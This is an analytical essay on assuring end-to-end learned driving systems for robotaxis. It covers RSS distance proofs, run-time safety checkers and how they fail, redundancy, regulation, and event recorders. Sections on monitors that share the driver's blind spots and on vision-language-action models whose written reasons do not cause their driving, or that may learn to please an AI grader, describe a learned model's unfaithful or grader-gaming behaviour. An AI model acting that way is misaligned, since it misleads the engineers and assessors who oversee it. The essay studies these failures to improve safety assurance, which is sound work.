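If one car follows another at 15 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 0.5-second response time before braking at 4 m/s², it travels 7.75 metres before it brakes and 32 metres while braking. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 14.1 metres, so the safe distance is about 25.7 metres. If the two cars are driving towards each other at the same speed, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, which is 79.5 metres when both respond and brake as the rear car did.

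If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond properly, which means braking at b_r or harder once the response time is over. The proof that it never hits the front car works by induction. The car starts from a safe distance, and if that distance becomes unsafe, the formula guarantees that the car can stop in time. It may drive normally again only once the distance is safe, so the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe.

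These rules fit the simplex architecture well because the monitor can check the distance and the safe controller can carry out the proper response. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the learned driver regains control only when the car meets the distance condition with some margin, which helps prevent rapid switching between the two controllers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the distance rules for cars driving in the same direction and in opposite directions.

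### Where the formula stops being safe

The proof depends on the numbers the maker puts in. If worn tyres reduce the robotaxi's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe distance rises from 25.7 to 36.4 metres, and the proof no longer covers a car that still keeps 25.7 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists other causes of error, including ice, slopes, bends, overheated brakes and inaccurate sensors. The robotaxi also can't measure how hard the car in front can brake.

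Assuming the worst about everything would make the car nearly useless. If the maker assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, the robotaxi would need a gap of 39.75 metres at 15 m/s, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this rule would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as a flat dry road or an icy hill, each with its own limits. The proof then holds within each set, and the remaining risk is that the car applies the limits for the wrong set.

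They also found that the formula can give too short a distance when the rear car has the better brakes. It compares only where the two cars stop, but they can collide while both are still moving. Suppose a robotaxi at 16 m/s approaches an overloaded truck moving at 8 m/s. The truck starts braking at 2 m/s², and the robotaxi holds its speed for half a second before braking at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 8 metres, but the robotaxi needs 11. The original proof is still correct because it assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but a manufacturer who used the formula outside that condition would get an unsafe result.

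### A checker that shares the driver's blindness

All of this requires the checker to have detected the car in front. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) notes that RSS assumes perfect detection of all road users. If the learned perception misses a stationary van, a checker that uses the same perception has no distance to put into the formula and lets the car drive on. The proof is still correct under its assumption, but it doesn't cover a van that the perception missed.

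The robotaxi's end-to-end model may not produce a list of vehicles for the checker to use. If the maker extracts one from inside the model, the checker will tend to miss whatever the model misses. Waymo may have a milder form of this problem. Its validation layer is separate, but according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the foundation model that generates the car's path also produces signals for validating that path.

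A checker can instead have its own simple perception system. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) used a conventional geometric method to find obstacles in lidar data. The method is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. The researchers used this guarantee to calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

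The checker was tested in the CARLA simulator with an end-to-end driver that could not respond to a parked obstacle, because its actions were replayed from an empty road. With the obstacle in its lane, the unprotected car crashed in all ten runs, and the car with the checker stopped in all ten. With the obstacle in the neighbouring lane, the unprotected car completed all ten runs, but the car with the checker stopped unnecessarily in nine of ten.

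To reduce these stops, they let the checker use the learned driver's lane detection, so it braked hard only for obstacles in the car's own lane. The car then completed seven out of ten runs. They proved that the checker can't safely use any learned output on which the driver's obstacle detection depends, because one error could then disable both the checker and the obstacle detection. They allowed lane detection because obstacle detection doesn't depend on it.

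In an end-to-end model, lane and obstacle detection may rely on the same internal features, so dazzling sun could spoil both. Bansal and colleagues accept that their guarantee doesn't cover this case and call the added risk marginal, but under their own equations it could be large. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 10% of the time, an unnoticed obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the checker that uses lane data half the time. If both detections fail, the crash probability is 10% with the original checker and about 50% with the one that uses lane data.

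The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that any obstacle is either stationary or a vehicle moving away from the car, so it does not cover a child running across the road.

### Unfamiliar input and uncertainty

Another kind of monitor looks for signs that the model may be unreliable in the current situation. A detector of unfamiliar input, like the one in SMIRK's safety cage, raises an alarm when a camera image doesn't resemble the training data. A monitor can also estimate uncertainty from the model's own output, for example by comparing several separately trained copies and measuring how much their outputs differ. Either method could warn the robotaxi about an overturned lorry that no rule describes.

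An alarm for unfamiliar scenes can go off at something harmless, such as a new mural, and miss a danger that looks familiar. Copies of a model trained on the same data can also agree on the same mistake. SMIRK responded to the alarm by not braking, so it missed many construction workers. A robotaxi should slow down instead.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) compared several monitors on Apollo, a modular driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Each monitor had to warn of any collision that would occur within the next three seconds. One calculated the time to collision, one used RSS, and SelfOracle looked for unfamiliar images. FusionMonitor was a network that Cheng and colleagues trained on the outputs of Apollo's modules. They set each monitor's threshold to aim for false alarms in 5% or 1% of safe frames. The table shows the share of dangerous frames each monitor caught.

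| Monitor | Highway, 5% | Junction, 5% | Highway, 1% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 22% | 0% | 2% |
| RSS | 32% | 27% | 11% | 10% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 53% | 8% | 24% |
| FusionMonitor | 47% | 76% | 18% | 54% |

The RSS monitor relied on Apollo's own perception, so perception errors may explain some of its misses, but Cheng and colleagues didn't repeat the test with perfect perception. They suggest another cause, which is that before a car cuts in, safe and dangerous scenes can have speeds and distances too similar for a formula based on them to tell the scenes apart. The test used RSS only to predict crashes, and the car never carried out the braking that the RSS proof requires, so the results don't contradict the proof.

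FusionMonitor did best, but it is another learned component that someone would have to assure. At the 5% setting on the highway, about four in five of its warnings were false. Requiring several warnings in a row would remove brief false alarms, but it would also miss more crashes. SelfOracle gave at least one warning before 97% of the highway crashes, but gave ten in a row before only 12%.

### What Argus prevented

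A warning helps only if the car then does something safer. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that monitors an end-to-end driver and takes over from it. Argus predicts where the car and other road users will be over the next three seconds, and draws enlarged boxes around them to allow for errors. If the boxes overlap in enough recent frames, a rule-based driver takes over. It can steer around obstacles as well as brake, and it returns control to the end-to-end driver after a run of frames without a hazard. Argus also takes over if the car is about to ignore a stop signal or has stalled.

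The team tested Argus with three end-to-end drivers on 240 simulated routes, 220 short and 20 long, and averaged the results of five runs. The team reports that Argus prevented 64% of violations, a figure that is the unweighted average of the reductions in collisions, missed stop signals and stalls on each set of routes, six in all. Collisions per kilometre fell by 51% on the short routes and 66% on the long ones.

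These improvements are large, but the drivers were very poor to begin with. Even with Argus, the cars had 4.3 to 5.2 collisions per kilometre on the short routes, which the benchmark's designers had filled with hazards. No car completed a long route without a violation.

Giving Argus perfect information from the simulator helped only a little, cutting collisions on the short routes by 57% instead of 51%. Most of the remaining collisions must have other causes, such as road users who moved in ways Argus didn't predict. The team's formal guarantee assumes accurate perception and covers only stalling, the switch of control, and rear-end collisions with whatever is ahead. The rule-based driver's speed formula uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what most cars are designed for, so the maker of a real car would have to change the formula and test again.

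Argus took over before 94% of violations, but this doesn't show that the takeovers worked, because a takeover can come too late. About 64% of its takeovers were necessary, meaning that they came within three seconds of a violation. That share would probably be much lower in ordinary traffic. If real hazards were a hundred times rarer per mile and unnecessary takeovers stayed as common, more than 98% of takeovers would be unnecessary.

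### False alarms and unsafe stops

Even a tiny false-alarm rate can cause many unnecessary takeovers across a fleet. The robotaxis process 45 billion frames a year from one camera position. If one in a million of those frames caused an unnecessary takeover, there would be 45,000 a year, or about 123 a day.

Each false alarm can be dangerous. Suppose a human driver follows 15 metres behind a robotaxi, both at 15 m/s, and reacts in 1.5 seconds before braking at 6 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s² for a shadow, the driver behind needs a gap of about 27 metres and will hit it. If it brakes at 3 m/s², a gap of about 7 metres is enough. The checker should therefore slow the car gently when the evidence is weak and brake hard only when the danger is clear. But gentle braking takes more distance, so the checker has to react sooner, when its evidence is weaker.

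A factory robot can often make itself safe by stopping, but a car that stops on a level crossing, in a tunnel or outside a fire station creates a new danger. Moving out of the way can also cause harm, as when a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. The mitigated risk condition therefore has to depend on where the car is and what has just happened. Reaching the roadside also requires perception and steering, so if the car is stopping because its learned perception failed, the fallback needs another way to find a clear path.

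Argus reduces this problem by driving on. In a smaller test on ten routes, it still stalled about once per kilometre when it could only adjust its speed, but never when it could also steer around obstacles. Bansal and colleagues had a similar result in another simulator. When their checker alerted the planner to an obstacle it had missed, the planner found a way past in 29 of 39 runs. Their end-to-end driver couldn't accept such information, so the checker could only stop it. The robotaxi's maker should therefore build the model to accept constraints from the start.

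### A second driving system

The most capable fallback is a complete second driving system. NVIDIA sells software that pairs an end-to-end system with a safety-certified conventional one. Mobileye runs one perception system on cameras and another on radar and lidar. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) justifies this redundancy by showing that if each system fails with probability p and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability p².

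Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* concludes that redundant systems can be validated with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. This is true only if the systems fail independently. If each system misses a hazard once in 10,000 hours, two independent systems would both miss one once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of the misses had a shared cause, such as heavy rain, both would fail about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Testing each system separately can't reveal this, so the maker has to look for shared failures, for example by running both systems on the same difficult recordings.

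The two systems will also disagree. If either can stop the car, the car will brake for false alarms from both, but if both have to agree before it brakes, a hazard missed by just one system can cause a crash.

### Whether a certifier can ask less of the learned driver

A checker lets engineers prove some properties of a car even when nobody can verify its learned driver, which is a good reason to relax some demands on the model. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles, or 2,500 times a year across the fleet, the robotaxi's model made an error that would injure someone without a checker. A checker that prevented 99% of these injuries would leave 25 a year, compared with about 94 injury crashes at the human rate. One that prevented half, roughly the share of collisions Argus prevented on the short routes, would leave 1,250.

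The maker can also test the checker much faster than the whole car. To be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than 1% of errors, the maker needs to test it on about 300 independent errors and see no misses. The maker can create these errors deliberately, as Bansal and colleagues did, but artificial errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

Retraining the model doesn't change the checker, so proofs about the checker's rules and braking remain valid. But the share of errors the checker catches depends on which errors the model makes. If retraining halved the model's errors to 1,250 a year but raised the share the checker misses from 1% to 4%, injuries would double from 25 to 50. The maker therefore has to test each new model together with the checker.

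No run-time checker covers every situation. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) recommends using whatever safety rules exist and relying on the unverified driver in situations they don't cover. This is sensible engineering, but in those situations the certifier has only the evidence about the model. Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones in 2026 even though they had a validation layer.

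A certifier could therefore reasonably decide hazard by hazard whether to ask for less evidence about the learned driver. For parked vehicles, most of the safety argument could rest on a lidar checker with a proven stopping distance, provided that the car stays below the speed covered by the proof and has a safe place to stop. No checker described here offers a comparable guarantee for a child who might step off the kerb, so the maker still needs the full evidence about the learned driver for that hazard.

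## Meeting demands for explanation

Suppose a robotaxi turns right in the rain, brakes late and knocks down a cyclist in a dark coat. The run-time checker did not intervene. Several people will each want a different explanation.

| Who asks | What they want to know | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What made the car brake late, and what to change | Reruns of the recorded drive with one condition altered |
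| Assessor | Whether the crash disproves a claim in the safety case | The tests and data behind that claim |
| Crash investigator | What happened, in what order, and whether it could happen again | Time-stamped records of sensor data, planned paths and braking |
| Passenger | Why the car stopped, and whether it is safe to get out | A short, accurate message |
| Cyclist | Whether the company is at fault | Evidence that an independent expert can check |

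These requests concern a single decision, the whole system, and how the company developed it. Answering one may not help much with the others. The maker could show the cyclist every training procedure it followed without explaining why this car braked late. And if engineers found that spray on a camera lens had hidden the bicycle, the assessor would still not know how often that happens.

### What the rules ask for

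Binding vehicle rules mostly concern the system and its development. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer applies for approval with a document describing the driving system, and the assessment relies heavily on traffic scenarios. UN Regulation 185 requires a safety case, audited processes and recorded data. Neither regulation requires an explanation of how the model reached a particular decision.

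Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role an AI system played in certain decisions that significantly affect them, such as a refusal of credit. The cyclist can't use this right, because the exemption for vehicles covers Article 86 too.

The UN drafting group has one narrow proposal about giving reasons, made in September 2026 by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC. It covers cars that hand control back to a person. If the system breaks off the handover, it would have to tell the user promptly that it has done so and why, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This requirement is reasonable because hand-written code usually manages the handover and can report the exact condition that stopped it, such as a driver who did not respond. Nobody can extract the reason for late braking from a trained model in the same way.

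Aviation regulators have gone further. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) included explicit explainability objectives in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, and in November 2025 it proposed turning much of that guidance into formal specifications. In the guidance, EASA asks applicants to list who needs explanations and what each of them needs, then choose methods that meet those needs. The system should indicate the level of confidence in its output, check that its inputs stay within the intended limits, and record what investigators would need to explain its behaviour later. Pilots and other users should also get explanations that are clear, relevant and timely.

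EASA wrote these objectives for AI that assists people or works alongside them. A pilot who receives a recommendation to divert has to decide whether to follow it, so the reasons matter at that moment. A robotaxi passenger has no such decision to make, so the objectives for users would need rethinking, but those for engineers and investigators would suit a robotaxi quite well.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, covers autonomous systems in general. It rates transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 means documentation, level 3 means they can ask why the system has just done something, and level 4 means they can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The standard doesn't specify the level a robotaxi must reach. It defines transparency as honest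 information that is relevant to the causes of the behaviour. This is the hard part for a driving system that uses machine learning, because a model can easily produce a fluent answer to "why did you brake?" that has nothing to do with the cause.

### Four kinds of explanation and how they mislead

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Software typically calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the map for the late-braking robotaxi is bright over the cyclist, the model was sensitive to those pixels, but it may not have recognised a cyclist. The map could look the same if the model had treated the bicycle as parked. Some maps don't even show where the model was sensitive, and mostly trace the edges in the picture. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that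 certain popular methods still produced similar maps.

Readable intermediate outputs, such as a map of occupied space, are more specific. If the cyclist is missing from the map, the engineer has a place to start investigating. But if erasing objects from the map doesn't change the planned path, the cyclist's presence on the map shows only that information about the cyclist existed somewhere in the network.

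In a counterfactual test, engineers change one condition and run the model again. They might remove the spray from the recorded images and find that the car brakes sooner. This is much better evidence of a cause, provided that the edit changes nothing else. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared three tools for removing objects from real driving footage. They chose the one that also erased shadows, reflections and glare, and still discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail light.

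A clean edit can also mislead. Suppose the spray and the dark coat were each enough to delay the braking. Changing only one of them would not remove the delay, so an engineer who tests one condition at a time would wrongly conclude that neither caused it. The engineer also has to test combinations, and their number grows quickly with the number of conditions.

The fourth kind of explanation is written reasoning from a vision-language-action model, such as "slow down for the cyclist ahead". It is the easiest for a passenger to understand. Developers often train these models on explanations that sound right to people, so the text can be plausible even when it does not describe what caused the car's action.

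### What makes a stated reason faithful

A faithful explanation reports what caused the output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Writing text before choosing a path might help a model drive better even if the text doesn't describe how it chose the path.

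The difference can be put in terms of probabilities. Let o be what the car's sensors record, z the written reason and a the path. The model first produces a reason and then a path that can depend on both the reason and the sensor data:

p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) × p(a | z, o)

To test whether the written reason z influences the path a, researchers keep the sensor data o fixed and replace z with a different reason z′. If the distribution of paths stays the same for every z′, the reason has no influence. Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition describes the opposite extreme, in which the sensor data affect the path only through the reason, so that p(a | z, o) = p(a | z).

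No car could drive well under that definition, because a reason such as "slow down for the cyclist ahead" doesn't describe the curve of the kerb, which the car must also take into account. A weaker, realistic requirement is that the stated reason should be one of the real causes of the car's path, and that changing the reason should change the path in the direction its meaning implies.

### Tests that change what the model sees

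The simplest test is to remove the images. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built the DriveBench benchmark and tested 12 models on clean images, 15 kinds of damaged image and no image. On multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving, where guessing scores about 33%, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the images and 59.5% without them. On open-ended questions, it kept about 95% of its score without the images. The questions included the camera's name and the object's position in the picture, which was often enough for a plausible guess.

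Other models did depend on the images. Without them, the largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on the same multiple-choice questions. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The control is still worth running because it exposed a fault in the grading as well as in the models. The AI grader gave good marks to explanations of images the model had never received.

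A harder test is whether a model can tell which objects matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objects in a scene by their effect on the car. At a junction, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb has no effect yet but would if they stepped out, and a parked car off to the side is irrelevant. On 7,285 questions about such scenes, the best of 13 models scored 70.6%. Guessing would give about 46%, because most questions have two possible answers and the rest have four.

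Chembu and colleagues also asked driving models to plan a path through an altered scene, such as one with the light changed to red. The models' accuracy on these paths was uncorrelated with their accuracy on the questions. The study tested so few models that only a strong correlation would have shown up, but assessors still have reason for caution, because a model that correctly explains why a red light matters may not plan to stop for one.

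### Tests that change the stated reason

Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed and edited the reasons that four driving models had produced. Some edits reversed the decision in the text, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", while others deleted the text. Any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then expressed the remaining change in the path as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

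In a separate comparison, they checked how often the unedited path ended on the side that the text had stated.

| Model | Path ends on the stated side | Effect of changing the meaning | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 89–93% | 1–10% | 19–26% |
| ORION | Too few cases | −1% to 4% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 49% | 2–15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 46% | 14–19% | Under 1% |

AutoVLA's text predicts well where the car will go, but changing the text's meaning hardly changes the path. The text and the path probably both follow from the same earlier processing of the scene, so they agree without one causing the other. Alpamayo-1.5's text does influence the path, but whether it mentions left or right is almost no help in predicting where the path ends.

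Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and actions are weakly connected. For Alpamayo-1.5, this conclusion depends on using blanked cameras as the comparison. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and 19% of its effect is still 0.64 metres on average and about 2.1 metres at the end of the path, which could determine whether a car stops short of a crossing. The 46% figure may also make the connection look weaker than it is, because they judged which side the car moved to by where its path ended. On a left-hand bend, a car that nudges right within its lane still ends up to the left of where it started.

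The object-removal test gave a mixed result. After the researchers erased the object named in a model's stated reason, the new text never mentioned it as present, so the stated reasons did depend on the images. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, removing a stopped truck changed the stated manoeuvre from a nudge right to a nudge left, while the path stayed roughly the same.

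Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran a similar comparison in the CARLA simulator and found that ORION's text affected its planned path regardless of what the text meant. The text agreed with ORION's choice of speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation, which looks like evidence of faithful reasoning. However, inserting text that ORION had produced while braking shortened the planned three-second path by 0.44 metres on average, while the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres. A string that repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

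Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the text inserted into its reasoning. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a statement that it should brake for a car, although the road was empty, the simulated vehicle travelled about 20 metres less than normal in six seconds. This effect was much larger than the one Manalu and colleagues measured, partly because the error accumulated as the vehicle drove. The model may also have relied more on the text because it had learned from real roads and the simulator's images were unfamiliar. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

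Both studies found that agreement between a model's text and its actions is poor evidence that the text caused the actions. An assessor who only compared the robotaxi's stated reasons with its driving would have preferred ORION, even though ORION's reasons did not affect how it drove.

### A faithful reason can still be wrong

If a car's stated reason affects how it drives, a false reason can make it drive wrongly. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 outputs of Alpamayo-1.5 and judged the stated reason unreliable in 50 of them. In 43 of those, the images didn't support what the text described. For example, one reason described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead. Only 16 of 42 reasons for lane changes were reliable. The researchers picked scenes for variety, so these proportions can't be generalized to ordinary driving.

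If a robotaxi braked for a vehicle that wasn't there and gave that vehicle as its reason, it would be faithfully explaining a mistake. The explanation could help an engineer, but it would not make the braking safer for the driver behind. A strong link from text to path also gives more influence over the path to anyone who can influence the text, for example with a misleading sign. Developers who strengthen the link without making the reasons more accurate could therefore make the car less safe.

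Mismatches are still a useful warning sign. Of the 100 outputs with reliable reasons, 26 had a path that did not match the reason. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built a run-time monitor that uses a language model to compare the text with the path. Given only raw coordinates, it often misclassified ordinary bends as lane changes. Adding the lane's position raised its F1 score from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

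The monitor depends on the reason being reliable, which people had confirmed by hand. On the road, the robotaxi would need another way to check this. An independent check on whether there is a vehicle ahead would be valuable even without the text.

Developers can also train a model so that its explanations agree with its driving. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to check five links, from the image through a description, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre to the path. They then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks. The rewarded model passed all five in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only on path accuracy. The rewarded model's path error was about 4% larger.

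They also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The text and the path both responded properly in about five scenes (7.6%), against three (4.5%) for the path-only model, and these numbers are too small to show an improvement. The evidence for the gain in agreement is much stronger, but Google's Gemini model both labelled the checker's training data and graded the results, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every check and still compute its path without using the text.

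### Japan's three concerns

Regulators are only beginning to deal with demands for explanation. Japan's October 2026 proposal on end-to-end systems raises three concerns, about visibility, reproducibility and root causes, which need different remedies.

Reproducing the model's output is the easiest demand to meet. The robotaxi's model weights don't change between releases, so if the car has stored its sensor data, software version and timing, the maker can run the same model on the same inputs. Some models, such as the Alpamayo models, add random numbers when they generate a path, so the car has to record those too. Manalu and colleagues fixed the random numbers in their experiments for this reason. A rerun can confirm what the model did with the data it had, but it can't show how the cyclist would have reacted to earlier braking.

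Engineers can then look for causes by rerunning the incident with changes. They could clean the lens, lighten the coat and move the bicycle, separately and together. Suppose the car brakes late only when spray and dark clothing coincide. If the training data contains only a handful of examples of that combination, they could add more and retrain. If the late braking disappears, they have good evidence of a gap in the data, although retraining may have changed other things too. The "root cause" in a learned model is a set of conditions and a probable reason why the model handles them badly, rather than the faulty line an investigator could hope to find in hand-written software.

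Visibility is the hardest of the three because each method of looking inside the model can mislead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group that takes over Japan's proposal first meets on 7 December 2026, and its mandate calls for performance-based, technology-neutral rules. Requiring end-to-end models to be interpretable would fit that mandate badly, whereas requiring every maker to be able to reproduce the output its system produced before a serious crash would fit well, because that rule applies equally to modular cars.

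### Eriksson's laboratory on the road

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that the EU has already responded to opacity without looking inside the model. Eriksson builds on the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity in algorithms: companies keep them secret, most people lack the training to read them, and machine learning makes them too complex even for experts to understand. He adds a fourth source, the behaviour that emerges when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment.

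According to Eriksson, Regulation 2022/1426 responds in three ways. It restricts where and when the vehicle may drive. It requires scenario tests of the whole system's behaviour, but not of the mechanisms inside its components. It also relies on road testing and on surveillance after sale, which removes the clear boundary between testing and deployment. He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty and that the public have become subjects in a continuing experiment.

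This is hard to dispute as a description. The hypothetical fleet would need almost 11 years without a death to show that it matched the human death rate, so no authority can settle that question before approval. Medicines also go on sale with some risks still unknown, and regulators watch for side effects afterwards. But unlike patients, who agree to take a medicine, the cyclist never agreed to share the road with a robotaxi. This lack of consent is a good reason to publish safety results and to decide in advance what would make an authority stop the service.

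Eriksson's fourth kind of opacity is a weaker argument for explaining the model, because it would remain even if anyone could read the software. For example, two robotaxis with simple, published rules might each wait for the other at a junction until a cyclist tried to pass between them. Nobody would find this problem by studying explanations of one car's decisions.

### How much explanation to require

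One view is that good driving behaviour is enough to show safety, even without explanations. Examiners license human drivers after watching them drive, and people's accounts of their own split-second decisions aren't very reliable. Waymo's low injury rates on city streets would be good news even if nobody could explain the cars' decisions. But examiners can infer more from a human's driving test because they know how people generally behave. They can expect someone who stops for an adult in a red coat to stop for one in a yellow coat, whereas SMIRK, the simulated braking system, missed many images of a construction worker because its safety cage rejected them. A machine-learning system's behaviour also has to be tested again after each retraining.

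Others want evidence about the process, as in the Dutch proposal for an audited AI management system. An audit can reveal a gap in the training data before anyone is hurt, and its findings about how the company works remain partly valid when the model changes. But it can't establish that the resulting car is safe or explain this crash to the cyclist.

The third position is that authorities should require interpretable models. The best argument for it is that an engineer who could see what a model relied on would notice early if a car was doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose the robotaxi stops at crossings mainly because the car in front brakes. It would pass every test with traffic ahead and fail when it reached a crossing first. But a careful tester can find the same fault by removing the car in front, and that test works on any model.

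There is also no accepted measure of interpretability that an authority could enforce. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper that found Regulation 185 already contains requirements with no provisions for assessing them. A duty to give reasons would add another such requirement, and manufacturers could easily meet it by training a model to produce fluent text. ORION's reasons might well satisfy such a rule. The rule could even do harm if it led investigators to start from a confidently worded but irrelevant explanation.

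Approval should therefore depend mainly on behavioural evidence, with process evidence to show that the company can keep the system safe as it changes. Authorities could add two requirements without prescribing a type of model. First, the maker should be able to rerun a serious event and test alternative conditions, in front of an independent investigator if necessary. Second, if a safety case relies on an explanation, such as a saliency map or a sentence, the maker should use interventions to show that the explanation is faithful, and repeat this after retraining.

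For passengers, a short message from conventional code may be enough, such as "The car has stopped after a collision. Help is on the way." The company should give the cyclist a fuller explanation. After rerunning the crash, it might be able to report that the car began to brake 0.9 seconds after the bicycle came into view, that it would have begun after 0.5 seconds with a clean lens, and that braking that much sooner would have prevented the collision. These figures are invented, but an independent expert could check real ones against the recordings.

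## After approval: monitoring, updates, crash investigation and responsibility

An independent expert can check the company's account of the cyclist's crash only if the car recorded the right data and the company hands it over. After approval, the maker also has to look for problems that its tests missed, report them and fix them. When someone is hurt anyway, a court or an insurer decides who pays.

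### What the recorder keeps

Many ordinary cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. Chen and Hynd's advice to the British government, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025), explains that these recorders typically save data only if the crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. They may therefore save nothing when a car knocks down a cyclist. The UN rules require automated vehicles to have an additional system, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

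The DSSAD logs time-stamped events. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, these include switching the driving system on or off, leaving the design domain and falling back to a safe stop. Chen and Hynd add severe faults and requests for a person to take over. In a level 3 car, these records can show whether the person or the system was driving at the moment of impact.

A triggering event, such as a collision, makes the system save more detail about the car's motion and what its sensors detected. The April 2026 draft left open whether the saved data had to include images. A correction recorded by GlobalAutoRegs required images from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it. At 60 km/h, the robotaxi covers about 117 metres in 7 seconds, so the images should show when the cyclist came into view.

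The maker may store the data in the car or elsewhere. In either case, draft UNECE guidance requires that investigators be able to retrieve it through an interface that follows a public standard. In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 requires the data to be protected against tampering, including erasure. It also recommends enough space for 2,500 time stamps, which would cover six months of use at about 14 a day.

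Some data may still be lost. In February 2026, the UN's working group on recorders had not agreed on fire-resistant storage, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). In September, Britain listed recording after a car has reached its mitigated risk condition among the open questions, GlobalAutoRegs reports. For example, if a robotaxi hit someone, waited ten seconds and then pulled over with the person underneath, the images might end before the worst injury, unless the movement triggered another recording.

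### What the recording can't explain

The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) can show that a robotaxi braked late, but not why. Chen and Hynd developed a framework for comparing what the system planned, what the car did and what the maker had claimed. The comparison works best if the system produces intermediate results that can be recorded. The UN group has agreed on definitions for "detected objects", but an end-to-end model may never produce a list of objects. The maker could fill in that field from a separate detector, but an investigator might then read that the car had "detected" a cyclist whom the driving model had not responded to.

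Engineers who rerun the model to find the cause of a crash may need more than fourteen seconds of images, because the model may also use lidar, map data and a memory of earlier frames. If the car compresses the images to save space, the model may also react to them differently. The robotaxi's maker should therefore keep everything a rerun needs, even where the rules require less. It should do the same for near misses, since most of them never trigger a crash recording.

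### Reporting to the authorities

Under Regulation 2022/1426, the type of incident determines how quickly the maker must report it.

| When | What the maker reports | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Without delay | A collision with the system on that causes an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold | The car knocks down the cyclist |
| Within one month | Problems that need a remedy, such as driving outside the design domain or failing to reach a safe stop | The car drives into heavier rain than its limit allows |
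| Every year | Totals per hour or kilometre, including misuse, maintenance faults, tampering and cybersecurity incidents | Passengers open doors in moving traffic |

The yearly report must also show that the cars perform consistently with what the authority assessed before approval. If the robotaxi's safety case assumed that pedestrians come into view at least 15 metres ahead, but they often appear closer than that, the maker should say so in this report. Authorities can ask for the data behind the report.

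The maker can report only what it learns, which is a problem if another company runs the cars. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) deals with this by requiring the maker to have arrangements with any organisation involved in developing, building or deploying the system.

The UN rules set similar duties, and the drafters have spent much of 2026 working out which problems must be reported. One revision, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, defines a reportable performance problem as one that presents an unreasonable risk or goes beyond "expected variability or acceptable degradation". It also deletes references to reduced safety margins. Authorities will receive fewer trivial reports, but the maker decides how much variability to expect from its own model. If a robotaxi began to pass cyclists at 80 centimetres instead of 120, the maker might not report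 the change until the vehicle hit a cyclist.

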